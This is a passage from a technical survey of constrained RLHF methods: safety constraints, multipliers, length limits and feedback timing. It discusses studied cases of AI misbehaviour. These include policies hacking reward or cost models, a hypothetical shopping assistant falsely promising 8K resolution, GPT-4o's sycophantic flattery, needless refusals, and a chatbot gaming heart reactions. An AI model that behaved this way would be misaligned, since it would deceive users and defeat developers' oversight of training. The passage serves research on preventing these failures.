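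The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, and the harm comparisons trained a cost model. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, but a constraint compares the average score with a fixed limit. A limit on an absolute score makes sense only if someone has fixed where zero lies, as Latham and Moharrami (2026) explain in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. The cost model's training therefore also used the safe and unsafe labels to push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

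The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model that gave both harmless and harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, they collected new answers from the current model, had people label them, retrained the reward and cost models, and ran PPO with a multiplier that changed during training. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

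Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. Dai and colleagues also report that the moving multiplier balanced the two goals better than fixed weights, which they call "reward shaping". The human judgements matter most because the policy had trained against the cost model's scores. *BeaverTails* (2023) shows only that the same kind of training lowered Alpaca-7B's cost scores on prompts designed to provoke harm, and the training directly optimises those scores.

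### What an average limit allows

In the two-response example, individual responses under the optimal policy often exceed the limit. Each use of A has a cost of 1, five times the limit, but the many uses of B bring the average down to the limit. If A is a false claim about a television, the constraint allows the assistant to make one in any fifth of its chats, no matter which chats they are. If fewer than a fifth of customers ask for an 8K set, the assistant could lie to every one of them and stay within the limit.

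Dai and colleagues first applied their constraint to every possible response, then to the average instead, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every response will meet it. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". In their example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5, and any cost above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets the constraint even though half of its responses are unsafe.

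The same thing happened in training. One of the starting models already had an average cost below the limit, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint made it no safer, since the constraint already held. The paper's method, RePO, counts negative costs as zero, so an extremely safe response cannot offset an unsafe one. It trains on reward alone for safe responses and includes the cost only for unsafe ones. With this change, the number of unsafe responses in each training batch fell.

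Peng and colleagues prove that their version is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe. A language model can't quite meet that requirement, because it gives every string of tokens some probability, including unsafe ones. In principle, the multiplier would keep rising for ever. In practice, the method puts steady pressure on the model to avoid every violation, including those that an average would hide. It also gives up more reward. In the example, a limit of 0.2 on each response rules out A and reduces the value from 0.68 to 0.6.

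A simpler remedy is to allow only costs of 0 or 1. The average is then the share of responses that violate the rule, so very safe responses can't push it below the true rate. The violations can still fall on one group of customers, unless the developer sets a separate limit for that group.

### Aligning in two steps

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy, and adjusts the multiplier while the policy changes. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, found a way to do this one goal at a time. Their method, SACPO, rests on a property of the best policy under a KL penalty. If g is a safety score, that policy is proportional to

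π_ref × e^((r + λg)/β) = (π_ref × e^(r/β)) × e^(λg/β).

The part in brackets is, up to scaling, the best policy for the reward alone. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the result as the new reference model and train for safety with a KL weight of β/λ. In the example, the first step raises A from 50% to 98.2%, and the second, with λ = 0.54, lowers it to 20%. The order doesn't matter in theory, and each step can use DPO or a similar method without a separate reward or cost model.

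The formula needs the right λ, and SACPO has no procedure for learning it. Wachi and colleagues avoided updating λ during training because evaluations of a language model are noisy and each update requires more training. Instead, they tried a range of values. To reduce computation, they also tested a variant in which they trained one deliberately over-cautious model, then averaged its parameters with those of the helpful model in different proportions.

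The proven bounds on lost reward and excess cost hold if the true reward and safety scores are linear functions of known features and some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The bounds grow exponentially with the error in the scores and in λ, divided by β, so they are loose when β is small, which is when the policy has moved furthest from the reference model.

In the tests, GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harm. Wachi and colleagues kept these sets separate because they had noticed that a judge tends to rate safe answers to harmful requests as helpful too. Starting from the same Alpaca-7B model, DPO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety beat Safe RLHF on both measures. The results were much worse when the safety step used KTO, a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad, instead of DPO. The order of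 the steps also mattered more in some runs than the theory predicts.

### Primal-dual training on preferences

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, put the moving multiplier back. Annotators compare answers for helpfulness and for harm, but nobody compares them on reward minus λ times cost, so ordinary DPO can't train on that quantity directly. Their method, PD-DPO, first trains a policy π_r on the helpfulness comparisons. At the optimum for any λ, the cost of a response is

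(β/λ) × log(π_r/π) + a constant for each prompt.

The final policy π therefore makes a response less likely than π_r did in proportion to its cost, and the harm comparisons can train π without a cost model. For a given λ, the loss is the same as in SACPO's second step with DPO. PD-DPO adds a rule that adjusts λ using an estimate of the current policy's cost, computed from a fixed set of answers labelled safe or unsafe.

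Wei and colleagues prove that after K rounds, the lost reward and the excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, apart from errors due to limited data. They assume bounded rewards and costs, preferences that follow the usual formula for reward models, and a separate adjustable probability for every pair of prompt and response. A language model shares its parameters across all pairs, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. The error from limited data also grows if the policy moves towards responses that the comparisons don't cover. An online version removes this problem by collecting new comparisons, but they tested it only in a simulation with 30 prompts and 10 responses.

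A second method, PD-IPO, drops the assumption about how preferences arise. It limits the probability that annotators would find a response more harmful than one from the reference model. This removes the need to define a zero point for harm, but the limit is lenient if the reference model is itself harmful.

The table gives some of their results on a safety test set, scored with the open reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Higher scores are better.

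| Training | Llama3-8B safety | Llama3-8B helpfulness | Qwen2.5-7B safety | Qwen2.5-7B helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.9 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| SACPO | −0.2 | −1.4 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 2 | 12.2 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

All of these runs used a fixed λ, so they test a penalty. They show that a developer who can try several weights may do well without a moving multiplier. PD-DPO and SACPO have the same loss when λ is the same, so the large gap between them on Llama3-8B probably comes from differences in settings. Wei and colleagues tested a moving multiplier on Alpaca-7B, starting from the policy with λ = 2 and using 1,024 labelled answers. Less than an hour of extra training gave better results than the fixed weights.

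Both methods also inherit a weakness of DPO. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO rewards a policy for favouring the preferred answer more than the reference model does. The loss can fall while the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability, and this is most likely when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. In a two-step method, the reference for the safety step is a model trained only to be helpful. In the example, that model picks A 98.2% of the time, and A remains the more likely response for any λ below 0.4, even if annotators mark B as safer in every comparison.

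### Multipliers that oscillate

Without the KL penalty, the loop never settles on the two-response example. When λ is below 0.4, the policy always picks A and exceeds the limit by 0.8. When λ is above 0.4, it always picks B and stays 0.2 under the limit. One round of A therefore raises λ by as much as four rounds of B lower it, and training ends up repeating one round of A and four of B. Over each cycle, A appears 20% of the time and the constraint holds on average. But the developer releases only one policy, and it either breaks the limit every time or never uses A.

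The KL penalty prevents this only if the step size is small enough. In the earlier table, the loop settled with s = 0.5, but with s = 2 the share of A keeps swinging between almost nothing and about half.

Many guarantees for primal-dual training cover only the average over the run. The guarantee for PD-DPO applies to a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random, so a developer who wanted it would have to keep all K. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) aims to give a guarantee for the last policy instead.

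They explain the oscillation with a simple two-player game, in which one player changes x to raise x × y and the other changes y to lower it. Both x and y should end at zero. But if each player takes gradient steps of size α, the squared distance from zero grows by a factor of 1 + α² at each step, so x and y spiral outwards. An optimistic update corrects this by using a forecast of the next gradient, which is twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the cost was 0.3 above the limit in the last round and is 0.1 above it now, the update uses 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1. The multiplier therefore begins to fall before the cost reaches the limit, which reduces the overshoot.

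Li and colleagues prove that with optimistic updates, the distance of the policy and the multiplier from their best values shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a reference model that gives every response some probability, and a policy that meets the limits with room to spare. For a policy with shared parameters, the guarantee is only that the last policy ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on how accurate each update is.

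In a two-response test with a limit of 30% on the riskier response, the optimistic version converged, while the standard one kept oscillating. The researchers then trained Alpaca-7B with step sizes chosen to make standard training unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, and the standard version ended up less safe. This shows that the method tolerates poorly chosen step sizes, but not that it would beat a well-tuned standard run. The Alpaca-7B experiment also used ordinary PPO for the policy and applied the forecast only to the multiplier, so it tested just part of the algorithm in the proof.

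### Limits that no policy can meet

The guarantees above all need some policy to keep the cost strictly below the limit, a requirement known as Slater's condition. It also puts a ceiling on the best multiplier. Suppose a safe policy is under the limit by a margin m. At the best multiplier λ*, the Lagrangian's maximum equals the value of the constrained optimum, and the safe policy can't exceed it. So

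value of the safe policy + λ*m ≤ value of the optimum,

and λ* is at most the difference between the two values divided by m. In the first version of the example, always picking B has a value of 0.6 and a margin of 0.2, so λ* is at most (0.68 − 0.6)/0.2 = 0.4, which is exactly right.

A developer can use this ceiling to keep the multiplier from growing too large after a few bad batches. Wei and colleagues set such a ceiling and found similar results across a broad range of values. But a ceiling that is too low makes the constraint ineffective. If λ could not exceed 0.3 in the example, the policy would pick A every time.

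Now suppose B had a cost of 0.3. No policy could then meet the limit of 0.2, and λ would rise in every round until the reward had almost no effect. Capping λ would stop the rise, but the policy would still exceed the limit. Wachi and colleagues point out that when safety is the only constraint, a policy that refuses anything doubtful usually meets the limit. If the developer also sets a minimum for helpfulness, they can't rely on this, because it may be impossible to meet both limits. A multiplier that keeps rising is a warning that the limits conflict, and the developer has to relax one or improve the model before the run can succeed.

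### Hacking the cost model

A learned cost is a proxy too. Raising λ increases the pressure on the policy to lower its cost score, which it can do either by behaving better or by producing harmful responses that the cost model scores too low. In the second case, the measured cost falls below the limit and the training loop reduces λ, even though the constraint is no longer preventing harm.

One defence is to assume that the cost model somewhat underestimates costs. In the two-response example, if its average could be 0.05 too low, the developer can aim for a measured cost of 0.15. The policy then picks A 15% of the time, which lowers the value from 0.68 to 0.66 but keeps the true cost within 0.2.

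Latham and Moharrami turn this into a guarantee for training on a fixed set of comparisons. They consider two groups of people with different preferences, and maximise one group's average score while keeping the other's above a minimum. They use the amount and variety of data to calculate how wrong the second group's learned score could be, and raise the minimum by that amount. They then search for the smallest multiplier that meets the raised minimum. The resulting policy meets the true minimum with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the algorithm can't find a policy that exceeds the raised minimum by a margin, it stops and reports this instead of returning a policy that might fail. The true minimum may still be achievable, and more data may resolve the problem.

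The guarantee holds only if the true scores are linear functions of features the developer already has, the reference model gives every response some probability, and the algorithm calculates averages over all responses exactly. If the scores are not linear in those features, more data may not remove the error. The guarantee also covers only an average over a known set of prompts.

The experiment used about 74,000 training comparisons from the Safe RLHF project, with safety as the goal and a minimum for helpfulness. For each prompt, the policy chose between two existing answers. Average helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the minimum of −0.647, and the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. On about 7,000 test comparisons, the policy met the minimum. All these scores came from learned models, and the experiment used a simpler algorithm than the one with the guarantee. The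 results show that the multiplier can steer the scores to a target, but not whether people would agree with the scores.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other methods that build the uncertainty into the constraint. HC-RLHF requires the policy to meet the cost limit with high probability, given the limited data, and RAD compares the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. RAD also addresses safety compensation, because an average can look good while the worst responses get worse.

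To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of responses break a rule, a developer needs about 300 independent responses with no violations, since a model with a 1% violation rate would pass that test about 5% of the time. The responses must come from the final policy, and the labels must be right. If the cost model supplies the labels, a policy that has learned to exploit its errors will pass. Safe RLHF's repeated rounds help because people label the new model's answers and the cost model is retrained on those labels, but people can only correct the mistakes they notice. An annotator who can't see the shop's product table would mark a confident but false promise of an 8K picture as harmless, and 300 such labels would be enough for the assistant to pass the test.

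## Can constraints stop a model from exploiting an unreliable reward?

In the methods above, the constraint limits harm while training raises the reward as far as it can. If the reward is reliable only up to a point, a developer can limit the reward too. PAR's bounded reward does this for each response, so that very high scores add little extra reward. A constraint instead sets a target for the policy's average score, and the primal-dual loop adjusts the weight on the reward to keep the average at that target.

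### Finding the proxy point

Moskovitz and colleagues tried this in what they believed was the first study of over-optimising several combined rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. Two rewards were based on comparing each reply with the real one. METEOR measured the overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward was 1 if a classifier put both replies in the same category, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

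The experiment used the average of six other text metrics as its measure of true quality. Three measured overlap with the real reply in other ways, and three measured the variety and length of the text. The researchers chose these metrics because their average falls when a model over-optimises its reward, not to model human preferences. So the experiment can show whether a constraint helps when a proxy point exists, but not whether people would have liked the replies.

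To find the proxy points, the researchers trained policies on one reward at a time with no KL penalty. Each time, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both rewards, and it peaked at different reward values from those found separately.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose two rewards, x and y, both favour longer replies, and quality is x + y − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy. The last term represents the harm from their combined effect on length. With y at zero, quality peaks at 0.5 when x is 1, and the same holds for y alone. If training raises both to 1, quality is also 0.5. Quality is highest, at about 0.67, when both are two-thirds, so overlapping rewards can start to do harm at lower levels together than either would alone.

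### Four objectives

Moskovitz and colleagues compared four objectives built around the proxy points against ordinary PPO, which maximised a fixed weighted sum of the rewards with a KL penalty.

| Method | What training tries to do |
|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Bring each reward to its proxy point, using fixed penalties for missing it |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model, with each reward at or above its proxy point |
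| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum, with each reward at or below its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model, with each reward exactly at its proxy point |

The last three methods use Lagrange multipliers. In ξ-PPO a multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots. In μ-PPO a multiplier can't become negative, so a reward that overshoots may keep rising because training on the other reward pulls it up.

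ξ-PPO and μ-PPO achieved the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The intent reward under μ-PPO did drift past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. All-PPO kept both rewards below their limits but did worse, probably because its multipliers swung back and forth. The comparison gave ordinary PPO a fair chance, since the researchers used ten preliminary runs to choose its weights and the same number to find the proxy points.

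They had tuned those weights for runs of 128,000 steps. When they trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable than ordinary PPO. Fixed weights keep pushing the rewards up throughout training, whereas ξ-PPO stops at the threshold.

The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When they were 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. The final score was also worse with thresholds 10% too high, because training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Thresholds from the joint surface worked better than those from the separate runs.

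### The threshold needs the missing measurement

Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds within a single run, using the Nelder-Mead method. With two rewards, the method keeps three pairs of thresholds, which can be pictured as the corners of a triangle. It replaces the worst corner with a point beyond the opposite side, or, if that fails, moves closer to the better corners. For each new pair, the researchers used ξ-PPO to train the policy towards the thresholds, then measured the evaluation score.

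This search method reached a strong score in 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. But one search settled on a local peak instead of the best one. The range of achievable thresholds was also small, so the first triangle could easily have contained a good pair of thresholds by chance.

Both ways of finding a threshold rely on the evaluation score, which the proxy was meant to replace. If developers could easily measure true quality at every step, they would train on it instead. The method makes sense when they can measure it only occasionally, for example by pausing a run to collect human ratings.

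Such a developer could also train on the proxy and stop when the ratings fall. With one reward, this may work as well as using constraints. With several, the rewards may stop being useful at different times, and stopping early can only select a policy from that run. With constraints, the developer can aim for a combination of rewards that no earlier run reached.

The television experiment is a harder case. Utility fell from the start, so the proxy point was roughly the assistant's rating before training. A developer who looked only at the ratings could not have found that point.

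### A learned reward model

Moskovitz and colleagues used two simple text-comparison scores as rewards. Dai and colleagues later tested ξ-PPO with a learned reward model, as a baseline for their own method, which penalises tokens unlike the reward model's training data.

They made three changes. They had only one reward to constrain. They found its proxy point in several runs and used the lowest, to be cautious. They also replaced the smooth curve that kept the multiplier between −1 and 1 with a plain cut-off, because the curve made the multiplier respond too slowly for runs with so few steps.

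The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Response lengths also varied more unpredictably than with any other method compared. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to show when over-optimisation begins. Many different policies can have the same average proxy reward, and some produce much better responses than others.

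In theory, ξ-PPO should select the one of those policies that is closest to the reference model. With one reward and a multiplier ξ, this gives the same policy as a KL penalty with β = 1/ξ, so it has the same weaknesses. The constraint is more useful when there are several rewards, because it determines a separate weight for each.

The continuing drift suggests that training had not settled on that policy. Changes to the multiplier may cause some of the instability, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own method. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a steady proxy reward as evidence that quality is steady.

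### Putting a ceiling on a known exploit

If a developer knows how the policy exploits the reward, they can limit the exploit without changing the rest of the reward. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to find the exploit by working backwards from a model that has already learned it.

The first step is to reconstruct the reward. A network learns to pick out the trained model's response to each prompt from a set of five, where the other four come from the model before reinforcement learning. Under the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, the responses that became more likely are the ones that earned more reward, so the network's scores can estimate the original reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

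Next, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a small number of active features. The reconstructed score is a sum of contributions from features such as hedging phrases or repeated points. Finally, they collect 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking. They count a feature as part of the hack if it adds to the reward on those examples and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. These features form the hacking part of the reward, and the others form the clean part.

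The constrained method maximises the clean part and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average hacking part below a ceiling, typically 10–20% of its original value. Beigi and colleagues also tried training on the clean part alone, and subtracting the hacking part with a fixed weight.

These repairs were tested on three problems: over-optimisation against a proxy reward model, padded answers and needless refusals. In the table, the gap is proxy reward minus gold reward. The win rate compares answers of the same length, so padding can't raise it.

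| Training | Gold reward | Gap | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Fixed penalty on hacking part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Ceiling on hacking part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% |

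The ceiling and the fixed penalty did about equally well, and both clearly beat the KL and length penalties. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from identifying the exploit, not from choosing a constraint over a penalty. With a ceiling, the developer doesn't have to tune a penalty weight but still has to choose the ceiling.

This method depends on dividing the reward correctly. The reconstructed reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results show it as the maximum.) Beigi and colleagues also used the hacking part of the reward to detect hacked responses. It was useful but far from perfect, ranking a random hacked response above a random normal one 86–91% of the time.

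The paper does not test what happens when the division is wrong, but the objective suggests that training would probably suppress any useful feature placed in the hacking part. For example, if hacked answers often contained needless warnings, the policy might also stop giving warnings that people need.

If the method misses an exploit, the reward for that exploit stays in the clean part, which training maximises. Suppose the original reward favoured both padding and flattery, and the examples of hacking showed only padding. The ceiling would then limit padding, but training would still reward flattery. The run can appear to be going well despite this, as it can with a flawed cost model. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled examples require some prior knowledge of what hacking looks like, which limits the method's use against unexpected exploits.

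### Reward models and response length

Length is the best-studied exploit of this kind, partly because it is easy to measure. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with response length. The paper's correction reduced the correlation only to 0.468, the lowest of the methods it compared. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as other features that can raise a score.

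A longer answer may deserve its higher score, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that the reward model is wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests this better by comparing long and short answers to the same question. It found a length bias in every reward model tested, but not always in the same direction. Some newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, scored short wrong answers above correct ones.

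*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that gives each response two scores, one for quality and one for length. Training teaches the model to predict which response annotators preferred from the sum of the two scores. Extra loss terms push the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality score to be uncorrelated with that number. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

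Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal response lengths because AI judges tend to favour long answers. Subtracting a fixed amount per token improved results, and ODIN's two-score model improved them more, both with PPO and with a simpler algorithm without a critic. But in Fu and colleagues' test of PAR, a policy trained with ODIN still won none of its comparisons after a full epoch, so removing the reward for length had left other errors to exploit.

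Zero correlation between the quality score and length is also the wrong target if good answers really are longer on average. The score must then be too low for some long answers or too high for some short ones.

The correlation can also almost disappear overall but remain among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones training compares. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested a published correction on five reward models. On a set of general instructions, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. On school maths problems, the correction left all five models favouring longer answers.

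### Constraining length directly

A developer can also limit the length of the policy's responses without changing the reward model. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *L3Ms Lagrange Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate example conversations while keeping its average response length within a chosen range.

They enforced the range with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows steeply near a limit. It gives each constraint a multiplier of

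μ / (k × slack),

where k is the number of constraints and the slack is how far the average is inside the limit. Halving the slack doubles the pressure. A cap on the multiplier keeps it finite at the limit and beyond. Training gradually reduces μ, so the constraint has less and less effect until the average comes very close to the limit.

| Required average length (tokens) | Actual average | Prediction loss |
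|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 121.6 | 0.805 |
| 50–100 | 81.3 | 0.804 |
| 75–87.5 | 82.9 | 0.811 |
| 100–112.5 | 104.8 | 0.810 |
| 125–150 | 126.5 | 0.809 |

Every average response length fell within its range, and the loss hardly changed. The loss measures how well the model predicts the example responses, so it doesn't show whether the model's own shorter responses are as useful. Individual responses varied widely in length because the constraint applied only to the average.

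Dhillon and colleagues also compared the barrier with ordinary primal-dual training, using minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They found primal-dual training extremely sensitive to its learning rate. It also overshot the minimum scores and had a slightly higher loss than the barrier, for example 0.822 against 0.814 when both minimums were 3.

### When shorter answers get worse

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when training makes answers shorter. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a learned reward model, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained the model four times for each of three values of λ. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty. TriviaQA consists of factual questions with open-ended answers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

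| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers (50% is chance) | 72% | 65% |
| MMLU accuracy | Unchanged | Unchanged |

When the penalty cut length by 17%, factual accuracy fell by 15 percentage points and the model became more confident. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed them.

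Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a penalty removes the reward for one feature, training pushes harder on others that the reward model favours. For example, a length penalty discourages hedging because caveats add tokens. A simpler explanation for the lost accuracy may be that shorter answers leave the model less room to work towards a fact before stating it. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

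A constraint would not have avoided the problem because, with a KL penalty in place, limiting the average length to 170 tokens leads to the same policy as the fixed penalty on length that produces that average.

Shorter answers may also be more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people describing a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although measured flattery did not change significantly in the GRPO runs. A length penalty could similarly favour a false answer from the shopping assistant, because "Yes, it's 8K" is shorter than an honest explanation of what the shop has.

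They also prove that a developer can't tell a real fix from a substitution by scoring a fixed set of responses, even with the true reward of every response. The outcome depends on the reference model that training starts from, which can't be inferred from those scores. To tell the two apart, the developer has to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and measure what else changed. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none reported with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

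### Length limits on reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. If a process reward model scores that working, padding can raise the reward. *CoLD* (2025) addresses this in mathematics by subtracting a penalty from each step's score in proportion to the step's length. It also trains a second network to estimate how much of the score comes from wordy style, so that training can remove that part too.

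If a program checks only the final answer, extra working earns nothing unless it makes the answer more likely to be right. A length limit then serves mainly to save time and computing power, and it may cost accuracy. Consider a made-up model that faces equal numbers of easy and hard problems:

| | Accuracy with 1,000 tokens | Accuracy with 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 95% | 96% |
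| Hard problems | 20% | 60% |

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens. The penalty for the extra 3,000 tokens is then 0.15. Those tokens raise the expected reward for correctness by only 0.01 on an easy problem but by 0.40 on a hard one, so the best policy shortens only the easy answers. Average length falls from 4,000 tokens to 2,500, and accuracy falls from 78% to 77.5%. If the penalty is 0.15 per thousand tokens, the extra tokens lose 0.45, which is more than they gain even on hard problems, so the best policy shortens those answers too and accuracy falls to 57.5%.

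In this example, any penalty between about 0.003 and 0.13 per thousand tokens removes the padding and keeps the useful working. Constraining the average length to 2,500 tokens gives a penalty in this range without tuning. Capping every response at 2,500 tokens is much worse, because it allows padding on easy problems and stops the model partway through hard ones.

The effect of the average limit, unlike that of the fixed penalty, depends on how many training problems are hard. If nine in ten are hard, and the model uses 4,000 tokens on each hard problem and 1,000 on each easy one, the average is 3,700. A limit of 2,500 would then force the model to drop useful working, whereas a penalty of 0.05 would still remove only the padding. A developer who prefers a limit should set a separate one for each level of difficulty.

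GRPO's normalisation can turn even a tiny length penalty into a strong one. If every attempt in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by the length penalty, and the normalisation magnifies that difference. Training then favours giving up early on the problems that need the most work. Applying the penalty only to correct answers prevents this, if the penalty is small enough that a long correct answer still gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

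A developer can check whether a length limit is removing padding or useful reasoning by training with several limits and comparing accuracy on easy and hard problems separately. The overall average may barely change if most of the problems are easy and accuracy falls only on the hard ones.

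## Can feedback reflect later outcomes instead of momentary approval?

A constraint or a length limit controls how strongly training optimises a score, but it doesn't change who gives the score or when. Customers would still rate the shopping assistant before the television arrives, when they can only guess whether it will suit them.

### A rating at the end of a chat is a forecast

Liang and colleagues call this guess the foresight value. Let s be the true state of the world after the chat, such as which televisions really have 8K resolution, and let z be the customer's state of mind, including what they now believe. Let U(s, z) be the benefit the customer can expect if the world is in state s and they act on those beliefs. Then

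foresight value = the average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the customer's own beliefs.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. After an honest reply, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If the customer is instead 90% sure of a false promise, they expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 but get −1. Training on foresight therefore favours the false promise. More careful or more sincere raters would not fix this, because the customer is accurately reporting an expectation that the assistant changed.

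### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users saw a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

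The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably made the shift worse because they can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI didn't separate the effects of those changes from that of the ratings.

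OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on all three, so the test could not reveal the sycophancy that the new reward encouraged.

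In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The changes in the fuller account mostly concern testing and approval before release. They don't explain how the company would measure satisfaction weeks later.

### An immediate signal linked to later use

One way to avoid waiting for a long-term outcome is to find an immediate reaction that correlates with it. Meta tried this with the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several reactions with retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention.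 For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%.

Users reacted with a heart to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
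|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as a conversation closes, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version said goodbye on every turn in some chats. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. But if goodbyes remained twice as likely to earn a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 points of the 28-percentage-point gain. Most of the gain probably came from a warmer, more cheerful tone. The warmer replies were not necessarily true, since Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

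People who enjoy chatting may both leave more hearts and return more often, whatever the chatbot does, so the link with retention doesn't show that training for hearts makes people come back. The live test measured hearts, and Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to model. Retention is also a doubtful goal, because users who have become dependent on a chatbot return too.

To address the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This would replace their weighted sum with a constraint, but the reward would still measure how a reply feels when the user reads it.

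### Simulating the outcome before asking for a rating

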